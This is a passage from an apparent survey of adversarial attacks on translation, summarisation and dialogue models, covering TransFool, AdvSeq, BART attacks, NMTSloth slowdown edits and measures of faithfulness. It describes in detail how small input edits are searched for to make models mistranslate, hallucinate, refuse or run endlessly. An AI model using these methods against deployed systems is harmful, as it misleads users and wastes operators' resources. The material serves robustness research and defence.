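Lai and colleagues' illustrative example is also doubtful. It replaces the Chinese word for "reasonable" with an idiom that literally means "seek truth from facts" but often means "realistic" or "practical". The model's translation, "this approach is more practical", is fair. The backward model then used a plainer Chinese word for "practical", which lowered the overlap with the edited source. The second trip returned the English sentence unchanged, so the example met both conditions.

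Lai and colleagues offer some evidence that a lower γ selects more harmful examples. The attacked model averaged 11.2 BLEU on examples selected without the second condition and 8.0 on those selected with γ at −10. But the target-side loss can fall below −10 only if the new translation's reconstruction score is more than eleven times the reference's. Since that score is BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1, the reference must have scored below about 0.09. The models may therefore have handled these sentences badly even before the edit.

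### Training on bilingual adversarial pairs

Lai and colleagues also use their examples for training. They edit both the source and its reference translation so that the two still match, and call the result a bilingual adversarial pair. One language model proposes a new phrase for the source. An alignment program finds the corresponding phrase in the reference, and another language model replaces it with one that fits the new source. The process repeats until it has changed 20% of the source phrases. In one pair, "we resolutely support measures" became "we resolutely oppose measures" in both languages.

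They added the pairs that passed their test to the original training data. For comparison, they trained models with character swaps, with random replacements on both sides, and with pairs that passed only the single round-trip test. The table gives BLEU scores. The columns for deleted and swapped words show Chinese-to-English results, averaged over tests that altered 10%, 20% and 30% of the words.

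| Added training data | Chinese–English, clean | Words deleted | Words swapped | English–German, clean | English–French, natural noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.72 | 26.70 | 33.08 | 27.94 | 35.02 |
| Character swaps | 42.53 | 26.77 | 33.55 | 27.54 | 35.59 |
| Random replacements | 43.12 | 27.87 | 34.43 | 27.98 | 35.64 |
| Single round-trip test | 43.06 | 27.33 | 34.30 | 27.42 | 35.73 |
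| Doubly round-trip test | 43.48 | 28.43 | 34.82 | 28.37 | 36.36 |

The doubly round-trip test gave the best result in every column. Across all five kinds of artificial noise, it improved Chinese-English translation by 0.70 to 1.91 points over normal training. For English to German, the change ranged from a loss of 0.14 to a gain of 0.73. On the French test, which contained typing errors, grammatical mistakes and mixed languages from real users, the gain was 1.34.

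Random replacements account for much of the improvement in Chinese. They raised the score on sentences with deleted words by 1.17 points, compared with 1.73 for the doubly round-trip test, and the score on sentences with swapped words by 1.35 points, compared with 1.74. The pairs made by random replacement had not passed any test for adversarial examples, so much of the benefit may come from training on more varied sentences with matching translations.

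The second condition seems to help, since the doubly round-trip test beat the single one in every column. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the removal of fake adversarial examples. The condition may also remove pairs in which the edit produced nonsense, which would be poor training data whichever model had failed. Training on an equally large random sample of the pairs that passed the single test would have shown whether the filter itself made the difference.

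Character swaps look weak here partly because they are less suitable for Chinese, where swapping two characters can create another word, as with 故事 (story) and 事故 (accident). The noisy tests have a similar problem, because deleting a word can change the correct translation, but the scores in the table use the original references. Lai and colleagues therefore also report round-trip scores, on which their method had the best average for every kind of artificial noise. For deleted words in English to German, the round-trip score rose from 19.58 to 22.75. The ordinary BLEU score rose by only 0.22, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on the measure.

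### Inconsistency and poor translation

Michel and colleagues' criterion detects inconsistent outputs for equivalent inputs. The round-trip tests are meant to find a poor translation of a sentence that resembles one the model translated well. This broader target includes the election example, where the model wrongly gave the same output for two sentences with opposite meanings.

If an edit keeps the meaning of the source, the model's good translation of the original is also correct for the edited source. A better similarity score would not replace this advantage. Without the condition, the edited source may be ambiguous or meaningless, so a failed round trip could reflect a bad input instead of a weakness in the model.

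Round trips work better for comparing whole systems than for judging one edited sentence. Zhuo and colleagues found that neural systems' average round-trip scores closely track their average forward-translation scores across language pairs. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, sent texts through chains of four languages and back to English. They also tested six configurations of large language models on single-language round trips, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.94 with users' ratings. They accept that a correct round trip can hide a bad intermediate translation, but observed that stronger models often preserved awkward wording instead of repairing it.

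*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) replaces BLEU with a panel of language models that compares the original English with the English produced by the round trip. The judges don't need to know the other language, and they can accept a paraphrase that BLEU would penalize. The model being tested translates in both directions, so an error in either direction counts against it. That is reasonable for a benchmark of general translation ability, but calling a sentence an adversarial example is a narrower claim that the model failed on the forward translation of that particular sentence.

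## What counts as damage: loss of faithfulness and informativeness

Researchers who attack text generators other than translation systems look for two kinds of loss. An output loses faithfulness when it contains something the input does not support, and it loses informativeness when it leaves out content the task asks for. A round trip can test a translation because a good translation keeps everything in the source, but this doesn't work for summaries because a news article can't be rebuilt from one sentence about it.

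### One notice and four summaries

Suppose a model has to summarize this notice in one sentence: "The library on Mill Road will close on 3 May for repairs to its roof. It will reopen in September. Until then, readers can borrow books at the town hall." The reference summary is "The Mill Road library will close until September for roof repairs." The table gives four possible outputs with their scores on ROUGE-L, the version of ROUGE based on the longest shared word sequence.

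| Output | Faithful | Informative | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof repairs will shut the library on Mill Road until September. | yes | yes | 0.45 |
| The Mill Road library will close until September for roof repairs after a fire. | no | yes | 0.88 |
| A library will close. | yes | no | 0.40 |
| The town hall will close after a fire. | no | no | 0.32 |

The summary that invents a fire contains everything in the reference, so it loses only faithfulness. "A library will close" is true but omits which library and for how long, so it loses only informativeness. The ROUGE-L score is highest for the summary with the invented fire, and the correct rewording scores barely above "A library will close."

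How informative an output is depends on the task. "Readers can borrow books at the town hall" would be a poor summary of the notice, but it fully answers the question "Where can I borrow a book in June?"

Researchers disagree about whether to penalize true additions. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, told human raters to count any addition against a text, even a true and valuable one. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, would accept additions that background knowledge confirms. In their example, an article about the 2016 London mayoral election does not give the year, but its summary does. However, more than 90% of the unsupported material from the best summarizer they studied was wrong.

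Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the input, for example by calling a candidate a former mayor, and extrinsic if it adds something from outside the input. Sharma and colleagues use "intrinsic" for both kinds, and "extrinsic" for claims that the model's training data do not support.

### Measures of faithfulness

FactCC is a classifier that decides whether one summary sentence is consistent with a document. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained it on about a million examples made automatically from CNN and Daily Mail articles. The consistent examples were sentences from the articles and paraphrases of them. To make inconsistent ones, they negated a sentence, such as changing "Snow was predicted" to "Snow wasn't predicted", or swapped a name, number or pronoun.

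On 503 hand-labelled summary sentences, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of its mistakes involved errors of common sense, which are hard to produce with simple rules. It also can't detect a contradiction between two sentences of a summary, because it checks only one sentence at a time.

FactCC works poorly when a summary condenses a whole article in new words, as *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) points out. XSum's one-sentence summaries of BBC articles are of this kind. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), the correlation between entailment measures such as FactCC and human judgment was about four times weaker on XSum than on CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

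QuestEval, by Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), generates questions and compares the answers. For an input *x* and a summary *y*, it first generates questions *q* with answers *r* from the summary and looks for the answers in the input:

$$\text{Prec} = \frac{1}{|Q(y)|} \sum_{(q,r) \in Q(y)} F_1\left(A(x,q),\, r\right)$$

*Q(y)* is the set of questions from the summary, *A(x, q)* is the answer that a model finds in the input, and $F_1$ measures the word overlap between the two answers. QuestEval then generates questions from the input and checks whether the summary makes them answerable:

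$$\text{Rec} = \frac{\sum_{q \in Q(x)} W(q)\left(1 - p(\text{unanswerable} \mid y, q)\right)}{\sum_{q \in Q(x)} W(q)}$$

The weight *W(q)* estimates how important a question is. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it combines faithfulness with informativeness.

Suppose the false summary of the library notice, which mentions the fire, yields four questions, and three of them have the same answer in the notice. Its precision is 0.75. If it also answers every important question about the notice, its recall is 1 and its score is 0.86. The true summary, "A library will close", has a precision of 1, but if it answers only one of three equally important questions, its recall is 1/3 and its score is 0.5. The false summary therefore scores much higher.

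QuestEval's word overlap also gives no credit when one text has "ACL" and the other has "Association for Computational Linguistics". On 239 XSum summaries written by BART, QuestEval's correlation with human judgments of correctness was 0.29. Precision alone had a slightly higher correlation, 0.33.

PARENT scores texts that describe a table. A run of words counts as correct if it occurs in the reference or if the table supports it. Its recall measures how much of the table and the reference the text covers, giving little weight to parts of the reference that the table does not support. This matters because 62% of the references in one large collection of biographies contained information missing from the table.

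Dhingra and colleagues illustrate PARENT with a table about Michael Dahlquist, a drummer from Seattle. A description that placed Dahlquist in the Grateful Dead had a BLEU score of 0.79, while one that correctly added "from Seattle, Washington" had only 0.73. PARENT reversed the order, scoring the false description 0.76 and the true one 0.84. But PARENT's simple word matching misses paraphrases. It would also barely penalize a text that swapped the dates of birth and death, since both dates are in the table.

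### Measures of informativeness

ROUGE measures how much an output overlaps with the reference, whether or not the source supports what the reference says. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check 500 XSum references against their articles. In 76.9% of the references, all three marked at least one word as unsupported. A model can therefore lose ROUGE points by leaving out a detail that the article doesn't support. ROUGE-L also had a rank correlation of only 0.162 with human judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.431 for an entailment classifier.

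But a measure of faithfulness is not enough on its own. Maynez and colleagues note that a summarizer would be perfectly faithful if it always copied the article's first sentence, so they recommend combining entailment with a reference-based measure.

For dialogue, researchers often use the perplexity of the reference, which measures how poorly the model predicts the human reply and does not evaluate anything the model writes. If someone mentions a morning run, a question about the route and a remark about the weather are both good replies. A model that gives the weather remark a higher probability will have a higher perplexity when the reference is the question about the route, even though its own replies are no worse.

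### The attack on BART

Wu and colleagues, whose attack made the output report two crashed aeroplanes instead of one, measured both losses for BART on three tasks. They took 2,000 examples each from XSum, WIKIPERSON and Dialogue NLI. WIKIPERSON pairs tables of facts about people with written descriptions. Dialogue NLI contains conversations, a short list of personal facts about a speaker, and candidate replies that follow from those facts or contradict them.

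The attack first ranks the input words by salience, which it measures by deleting each word in turn and recording how much the model's score for the reference falls. Starting with the most salient word, it tries the ten nearest neighbours in embedding space and keeps the first one that lowers the output's BLEU score. It repeats this for each following word until the edit distance exceeds 30 or the BLEU score reaches zero. Because it accepts the first harmful neighbour instead of looking for the most harmful one, a more thorough search could probably do more damage.

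The table shows the results. The last column follows from the scores, and some percentages in the paper's text differ from it.

| Task | Measure | Original input | Edited input | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | ROUGE-L | 35.96 | 32.83 | −8.7% |
| Summarization | FactCC | 16.74 | 14.18 | −15.3% |
| Summarization | QuestEval | 43.46 | 41.20 | −5.2% |
| Table-to-text | PARENT precision | 57.61 | 54.01 | −6.2% |
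| Table-to-text | PARENT recall | 97.54 | 93.17 | −4.5% |
| Table-to-text | PARENT F-1 | 71.56 | 67.19 | −6.1% |
| Dialogue | Perplexity of the reference | 10.30 | 12.01 | +16.6% |
| Dialogue | Perplexity of consistent replies | 22.08 | 22.75 | +3.0% |
| Dialogue | Consistent reply ranked first | 37.64 | 35.62 | −5.4% |

One XSum article reported the opening of an internet court in Hangzhou. The attack removed "Hangzhou" from the first sentence, changed "trial" to "experiment" and changed "people" to "public". The edited text still mentioned Hangzhou, Beijing and China, but BART's summary now said that "a court in South Korea" had opened. This is a loss of faithfulness because nothing in the printed passage points to South Korea.

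For summaries, Wu and colleagues scored faithfulness against the edited article, using FactCC and QuestEval, and informativeness against the old reference, using ROUGE-L. The fall in ROUGE-L counts as damage only if the edits kept the meaning. The falls in FactCC and QuestEval don't depend on this, because a summary should agree with whatever text the model received. A fall in ROUGE-L is also unsurprising because the attack chose its edits by their effect on BLEU, another measure of overlap with the reference. It did not use FactCC or QuestEval to choose them.

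However, the edits may have disrupted these measures as well as BART. QuestEval, for example, has to generate sensible questions about a trial that is now called an "experiment". Scoring the original summaries against the edited articles would show how much of the fall in scores comes from the measures themselves, but Wu and colleagues do not report this test.

The two kinds of score are harder to separate for the other tasks. PARENT uses both the table and the reference, and the labels on the candidate replies refer to the original dialogue. Wu and colleagues did not check whether the edited tables kept their meaning, because it is hard to change a table without changing its facts. In one table, Adam Darski of the band Behemoth became Damien Darski of the band Dream, and the birthday moved from 10 June to 10 April. BART copied all three changes correctly. It also invented a founding date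 for the band, but it had already invented the band's founders when given the original table.

BART did badly on dialogue even without an attack. On average, it assigned lower perplexity to contradictory replies (16.15) than to consistent ones (22.08), meaning it rated the contradictory replies as more likely. It ranked a consistent reply first in only 37.64% of cases. Each dialogue has ten replies of each kind, so a random choice would succeed half the time if these were the only candidates. A further fall of two points under attack is a small change from such a low starting score.

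### How much the source had changed

The edited articles have an average entailment score of 83.6. If that is the percentage of edited sentences that passed, about one in six failed. An article can have several edited sentences. If each article had three, and each sentence independently had an 83.6% chance of passing, about 42% of articles would contain at least one failure.

For a rough comparison, we can add source similarity to the relative decrease in score, as Michel and colleagues do. With a source similarity of 0.836, the sum is 0.92 for ROUGE-L, 0.89 for QuestEval and 0.99 for FactCC. All three are below 1, the score of an unedited text. These sums are imprecise because entailment scores and ROUGE are not on the same scale, but the damage is not clearly larger than the change to the source.

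Changes in meaning could explain most of the fall in ROUGE-L. If the edits changed the meaning of one article in six, and the summaries of those articles lost half of their score, the average would fall by about 8%. Wu and colleagues could have tested this by reporting results separately for edits that passed the entailment check. Their study is better evidence of a loss of faithfulness in BART's summaries than of a loss of informativeness, although FactCC and QuestEval are both weak measures on XSum.

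### AdvSeq

Wu and colleagues also developed a training method, AdvSeq, that creates two kinds of edited example while the model trains. The first, AdvGrad, shifts the embeddings of the input and output words slightly in the direction that raises the loss. As in the image attacks, these changes are too small to turn one word into another. The second, AdvSwap, replaces salient input words $x_t$ with real words. It chooses the replacement whose embedding lies most nearly in the direction of the gradient:

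$$\hat{x}_t = \underset{x_i \neq x_t}{\arg\max}\; \cos\left(\mathbf{e}_{x_i} - \mathbf{e}_{x_t},\; \nabla \mathcal{L}\right)$$

where **e** stands for a word's embedding. Unlike HotFlip's estimate, the cosine does not favour distant words.

AdvSeq does not train the model to write the reference from an edited input. It compares the model's probabilities for the next word with the edited input *x″* and with the original *x*, and trains the model to make them match:

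$$\mathcal{L}_{e} = \sum_{t} \text{KL}_S\left(p(y_t \mid x'', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),\; p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

$\text{KL}_S$ is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. If the model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the original input, and 0.6 and 0.4 for the edited input, the divergence is about 0.20. This comparison seems essential, because without it AdvGrad's ROUGE-L score on XSum was 36.89, almost the same as the 36.88 of ordinary BART.

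On unedited XSum articles, AdvSeq raised ROUGE-L from 36.88 to 37.69, QuestEval from 45.89 to 47.61 and FactCC from 23.64 to 24.67. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, ROUGE-L rose by one point and QuestEval by 0.35, but FactCC fell from 76.09 to 72.43. Wu and colleagues give more weight to QuestEval, citing earlier work in which it agreed better with human judgments. But the fall in FactCC is hard to dismiss, because FactCC was trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

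For tables, PARENT rose from 56.40 to 57.33 while BLEU fell by about a point. In dialogue, the perplexity of the reference fell from 10.9 to 9.8. On edited inputs, AdvSeq models lost less quality than the alternatives on almost every measure.

Two annotators also compared AdvSeq with ordinary BART on 100 examples from each of two datasets. On XSum, they found AdvSeq more faithful in 27% of cases and less faithful in 19.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. On WIKIPERSON, the figures were 40% and 19%, a much clearer difference. AdvSeq training takes about four times as much computation per batch as ordinary training.

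AdvSeq works as intended only if its edits keep the meaning. Some of its published edits are harmless, such as "New South Welsh" for "New South Wales". But Wu and colleagues' attack, which also searches among neighbouring words, changed June to April. If AdvSwap did the same during training, the model would learn to keep writing "June" when the table says April. In the Darski example, the AdvSeq model copied the new name and date, so at least in that case it had not learned to ignore such changes.

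### Reworded, refused and endless outputs

A reworded output may be as faithful and informative as the original, and comparing it with a single reference is an unreliable way to tell. In Scialom and colleagues' tests, ROUGE-1's average correlation with human judgments was 0.118 with one reference and 0.222 with eleven. A low overlap score is therefore a reason to inspect an output, but it does not prove damage.

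A refusal is uninformative, and it is also unfaithful if the model claims that the document lacks an answer it contains. Refusing is correct if an edit has removed the necessary information from the document. Sharma and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations when the document contains the answer, and several of their attacks deliberately steer the model toward "Unable to answer". But refusals and false answers have different consequences, because a user can see that a refusal is unhelpful but may believe a false answer.

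An attack can also make a model slow. A translation model keeps writing until it produces the end token or reaches a length limit. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *NMTSloth*, searched for edits that delay the end token by minimizing

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(p_i^{\text{end}} + p_i^{o_i}\right)$$

Here $p_i^{\text{end}}$ is the probability of the end token at step *i*, and $p_i^{o_i}$ is the probability of the token the model currently outputs at that step. Lowering the second term pushes the model away from the output that would normally lead to the end token.

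Inserting the letter "b" into one word of a German sentence increased the translation time from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds. Across three translation systems, a single edit raised the average CPU processing time by 85% to 3,153%, depending on the system and the type of edit. Attacks designed to make translations wrong, including Seq2Sick, did not slow the systems effectively.

Chen and colleagues examined the output limits of 1,400 public systems and found that nearly all were between 500 and 600 tokens. A much lower limit would reduce the delay but could cut off ordinary translations. In one collection of United Nations documents, half of the Chinese-to-Russian translations were longer than about 42 tokens.

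Some edits in *NMTSloth*, such as a stray letter, keep the input's meaning, but others, such as "Do Hello know who Rie Miyazawa is?", do not. The attack's test of success measures only the resources used to produce the output, not loss of faithfulness or informativeness. An overlong translation could begin with a correct sentence and then repeat itself. *LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended this kind of test to large language models.

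### When the output should change but doesn't

The reverse failure is over-stability, in which an edit changes the meaning of the input but the model gives the same output. If an edit changes the reopening date in the library notice from September to November, a summary that still gives September is wrong. Google Translate made this error when it translated "win the election" and "lost the election" the same way.

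A measure that compares the output with the edited input can detect over-stability, which a comparison with the old reference cannot reveal. For example, QuestEval would generate a question about when the closure ends, find "September" in the summary and "November" in the edited notice, and give the summary a lower precision score.

Large language models face a related problem when a document contradicts what they learned in training. Sharma and colleagues used questions from the FaithEval benchmark whose supplied documents are deliberately false. The correct response is to answer from the document anyway. Before any attack, five closed models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, answered 72% to 92% of these questions faithfully. On ANAH-v2, a benchmark with ordinary documents, all five scored 100%. ANAH-v2's questions are also easier, so the conflict with common knowledge may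 explain only part of the gap.

### Language models as judges

Researchers now often have a large language model judge faithfulness. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?* (2023) tested an early version of this on FRANK, a collection of annotated summaries, using one model for every step of a question-answering measure. Sharma and colleagues (2026) use a more direct method, giving the model the question, document and answer and having it judge whether the answer is faithful. Older measures remain in use, however. *QFS-Composer* (2026), a summarization system for languages with few resources, includes QuestEval in its evaluation.

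A judge of this kind needs no reference and can accept a paraphrase. But a single yes-or-no verdict does not separate loss of faithfulness from loss of informativeness, so Sharma and colleagues used another classifier to sort the failures. It labels failed answers for refusing, adding unsupported content, misreading the document, reasoning badly and not following the task. An answer can have more than one label.

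Some attacks also use a judge during the search and keep the edits whose answers it rates worst. Such a search may find answers that the judge rates wrongly. In Sharma and colleagues' human check of 150 random examples, the judge agreed closely with the two annotators on hallucinations, with Cohen's kappas of 0.799 and 0.860. But its mistakes may be more common among the attacks it counted as successful than in a random sample.

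## Attacks on machine translation

Translation was an obvious first target because a translation should carry over everything in its source, so any missing or changed content is an error. Researchers also already had large collections of sentences with human translations to use as references.

A mistranslation led to a wrongful arrest in 2017, when Facebook's system translated an Arabic phrase for "good morning" as "attack them". According to *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, the system had mistaken one Arabic word for another that differs by one character.

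### Typing errors and scrambled letters

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested how well three kinds of model could translate TED talks with spelling errors into English. In one test, they swapped two neighbouring letters inside every word of four letters or more. In others, they replaced one letter in each word with one from a neighbouring key or scrambled all the letters of every word. They also replaced 40% to 51% of the words in the test sets with natural errors collected from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays. The table gives BLEU scores for some of the models.

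| Language and model | Clean text | Swapped letters | Keyboard typos | Scrambled words | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 10.52 | 8.26 | 1.71 | 17.42 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |

Fully scrambled words are a poor test of a translation model, because people may not be able to read them either. But people can read scrambled words well if the first and last letters stay in place. Belinkov and Bisk gave a German speaker a passage about research at Cambridge that was scrambled this way, and the speaker translated it without trouble. In the char2char model's translation, "Cambridge Universtte" was one of the most important features of "the Cambridge Universtten".

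Ordinary users make far fewer errors than these tests contain. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in MTNT, a collection of Reddit posts with translations, are misspelled.

Spelling checkers gave limited help. Natural errors lowered Google Translate's BLEU score for French from 43.3 to 16.7, and correcting the text with Google's spelling checker raised it only to 21.4. For Czech, the checker lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2. The checker often suggested many possible word forms, and Belinkov and Bisk always accepted the first.

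Another model tested represents each word by the average of its letters' embeddings, so "noise" and "nosie" get the same representation and scrambling has no effect. The French version scored 34.26 on scrambled text, so it must have scored the same on clean text, about eight points below charCNN. It scored only 4.27 on keyboard typos.

Adding artificial errors to the training data was more practical. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that this recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to natural errors. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point. The training made no significant difference on MTNT, perhaps because few of its words contain spelling mistakes.

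### Removing or inserting one word

Belinkov and Bisk made their artificial errors at random. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou used gradients to estimate which character to replace, insert, delete or swap. They rejected any edit that produced a word in the model's vocabulary. Without this rule, the search could change the German "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), and a model that translated it as "nude" would be correct.

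When Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou edited every word, their search for harmful edits did barely more damage than random edits. For German, the best character replacements lowered BLEU to 4.50, and random ones lowered it to 6.87. With swaps, random edits did slightly more damage, lowering BLEU to 4.74 against 4.94 for the search. A model of the same design had scored 34.79 on clean German text in Belinkov and Bisk's tests, so even random edits left little quality for the search to remove. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou therefore proposed comparing attacks by how well they achieve more specific goals.

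The goal of a mute attack is to remove one word from the translation without disturbing the rest. In one example, changing "Auguste" to "Afuiguste" changed a woman's name in the translation from "Augustine" to "Rutgers". The goal of a push attack is to replace the word with one the attacker chooses. Changing "Psychotherapeut" (psychotherapist) to "Psy6hothearpeiut" made the model translate it as "psychopath".

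A German reader can probably still recognize the profession, so the push attack meets Michel and colleagues' criterion fairly well. The misspelled name is a weaker example because a reader can't be sure what the original name was, although "Rutgers" is wrong for either spelling.

A mute attack counts as successful if

$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{\text{adv}})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \geq \alpha$$

*T* is the original translation and $T_{\text{adv}}$ is the new one. $T_p$ is the attacker's ideal translation, which replaces the chosen word with an "unknown" marker and changes nothing else. A higher α requires more of the original translation to stay the same. An unchanged translation would also satisfy the formula, so the attack presumably must also remove the chosen word. By this measure, the gradient search was significantly more successful than random edits.

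### Word replacements as training data

Misspellings are easy to notice, so later attacks mostly replaced whole words. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, used reinforcement learning to find edits that lower a chosen score, such as BLEU. *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation* (2021) reports that extremely small changes to correct sentences revealed unstable translations.

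*Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (Cheng, Jiang and Macherey, 2019) uses word replacements mainly to improve training. For each word to be replaced, a language model supplies the ten words most likely to fit the context. The attack then uses the one whose embedding lies most nearly in the direction that raises the translation loss.

They also edit the decoder's input. During training, a decoder normally receives the correct preceding words, but in use it receives its own output, including any mistakes. Replacing some of the correct words prepares the decoder to continue after an error. The method mostly replaces words that the model associates with the edited part of the source.

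For Chinese to English, this training raised BLEU on clean validation text from 44.59 to 46.95. Most of the gain came from the decoder's side. A version that also trained the language models but made no edits scored 45.08. Adding edits to only the source raised the score to 45.23, and adding them to only the decoder's input raised it to 46.26.

When 15% of the source words were replaced with related words, the ordinary model lost 20% of its BLEU score and the new model lost 15%. The replacements were chosen for similarity and fluency, not for the damage they caused. Related words can differ in meaning, so part of each loss may come from correct translations of sentences whose meaning had changed.

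One of their examples fits both parts of the definition well. In a sentence about cooperation between China and Russia, the edit replaced one Chinese word for "close" with another. Before the edit, the ordinary model's translation named both countries, but afterward it said only "the two countries", which is less informative.

Another example changed "he" to "she" in the input, which Cheng, Jiang and Macherey call a minor change. The translation went from "he is a handicapped person" to "one of her handicapped people". The edit changes the meaning, because a correct translation must also change "he" to "she", but the new output is wrong for both the original and the edited input.

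### How TransFool searches for an edit

Sadrizadeh and colleagues designed TransFool to find fluent edits that resemble the original sentence. It searches for the source *x′* that minimizes the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Adv}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{Sim}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$$

The adversarial loss is the average log probability of the reference's *l* tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Adv}} = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{i=1}^{l} \log p(y_i \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

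Minimizing this term makes the reference less likely. Halving a token's probability lowers its log-probability by 0.69, whether the probability was 1 or 0.01. The search can therefore lower the term by making an already unlikely token even less likely, which hardly changes Michel and colleagues' loss.

The similarity term compares each of the source's *k* tokens with its replacement:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sim}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(1 - \cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}'_i)\right)$$

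Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}'_i$ are the embeddings of the original and new tokens. Unchanged tokens add nothing to the term, so it favours editing few tokens. Sadrizadeh and colleagues take the embeddings from a language model instead of the translation model because they expect those embeddings to reflect meaning better.

The same language model, *g*, supplies the fluency term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_g(x'_i \mid x'_1, \dots, x'_{i-1})$$

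This is the logarithm of the edited source's perplexity, so lowering it makes the sentence more natural according to the language model.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues set α to 20 and β to 1.8. Suppose the attack replaces one token in a 27-token sentence, and the embeddings of the old and new tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The similarity term is then (1 − 0.6)/27, or about 0.015, and multiplying it by α gives a penalty of 0.30. If fluency stays the same, the edit improves the attack's objective only if it lowers the geometric mean of the reference tokens' probabilities by more than about 26%.

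The search changes the translation model's embeddings, so it needs to convert them into the language model's. Sadrizadeh and colleagues replaced the language model's embedding layer with one that takes the translation model's embeddings as input, and trained the new layer and the language model together on ordinary English text.

In each round, TransFool takes a gradient step and then, like Seq2Sick, projects every embedding back to a real token. It picks the closest token by cosine similarity between language-model embeddings, and most positions return to their original token. If the resulting sentence is new, TransFool tests its translation and starts the next round from that sentence. Otherwise, it continues from the unprojected embeddings.

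Without the exception for repeated sentences, a small step could lead back to the same words every time. The search stops when the translation's BLEU score falls to 40% of the original score, or after 500 rounds.

The language-model embeddings helped preserve similarity. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues used the translation model's embeddings instead and adjusted the settings to keep the success rate about the same, source similarity fell from 0.85 to 0.78. In one sentence edited this way, "Oregon" became "Custom" and "biggest experiment" became "editions Licensee".

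### TransFool's results

An attack counts as successful if the translation loses more than half of its BLEU score. The table includes attacks that use the target model's own gradients and attacks that use the gradients of Marian, a smaller translation model. All translations are from English.

| Target | Gradients from | Success | BLEU lost | Source similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian, French | target | 69.38% | 57% | 0.85 |
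| Marian, German | target | 69.49% | 65% | 0.84 |
| Marian, Chinese | target | 73.82% | 74% | 0.88 |
| mBART50, French | target | 60.68% | 53% | 0.84 |
| mBART50, French | Marian, French | 70.19% | 58% | 0.85 |
| Google Translate, French | Marian, French | 67.83% | 55% | 0.85 |
| Google Translate, German | Marian, French | 67.42% | 65% | 0.85 |

The neighbour attack succeeded on 36.53% of the sentences Marian translated into French, and an untargeted version of Seq2Sick succeeded on 27.01%. Among successful attacks, source similarity averaged 0.76 for the neighbour attack and 0.56 for Seq2Sick, compared with 0.83 for TransFool. The first two averages rise to 0.82 and 0.75 when failed attempts are included.

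In a separate run, Sadrizadeh and colleagues used BLEURT, a learned metric, to score both the source and the translation. Source similarity was 0.64, and the translation's score fell from 0.73 to 0.32, a relative decrease of 56%. Adding the source similarity to the relative decrease, as Michel and colleagues do, gives 1.20, well above the threshold of 1. The result still depends on reference translations of the unedited sentences, and the search also used BLEURT to decide when to stop.

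In the human evaluation, annotators rated edits to 90 sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. Two people rated each item, and the analysis kept only items on which their scores differed by less than 30 points. TransFool's edited source sentences scored 66.4 for fluency and 67.8 for similarity to the original, a level the instructions described as roughly equivalent with possible differences in detail. Both scores were higher than those of the other two attacks.

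In another survey, people saw an edited English sentence and rated either the model's French translation of it or the human reference translation of the original sentence. The references scored higher, even though some no longer matched the English exactly. Sadrizadeh and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack made the model translate worse. But people might also prefer human translations to the model's when the source is unedited. Ratings of the model's translations of the original sentences would have shown how much of the difference came from the attack.

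### Changed names, numbers and claims

TransFool treats a changed name or number as a small edit. Sadrizadeh and colleagues argue that a model that translates a medical text well should still translate it well when the patient's name or a document number changes. This is reasonable if we judge the new translation against the edited source, but BLEU compares it with the reference translation of the original source.

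In its main example, TransFool changed "Oregon" to "Quebec" in a sentence that began "The most eager is Oregon". The French translation correctly named Quebec but no longer included that it was the most eager or that it was enlisting drivers. The edit changed the meaning of the source, but the model also made new mistakes.

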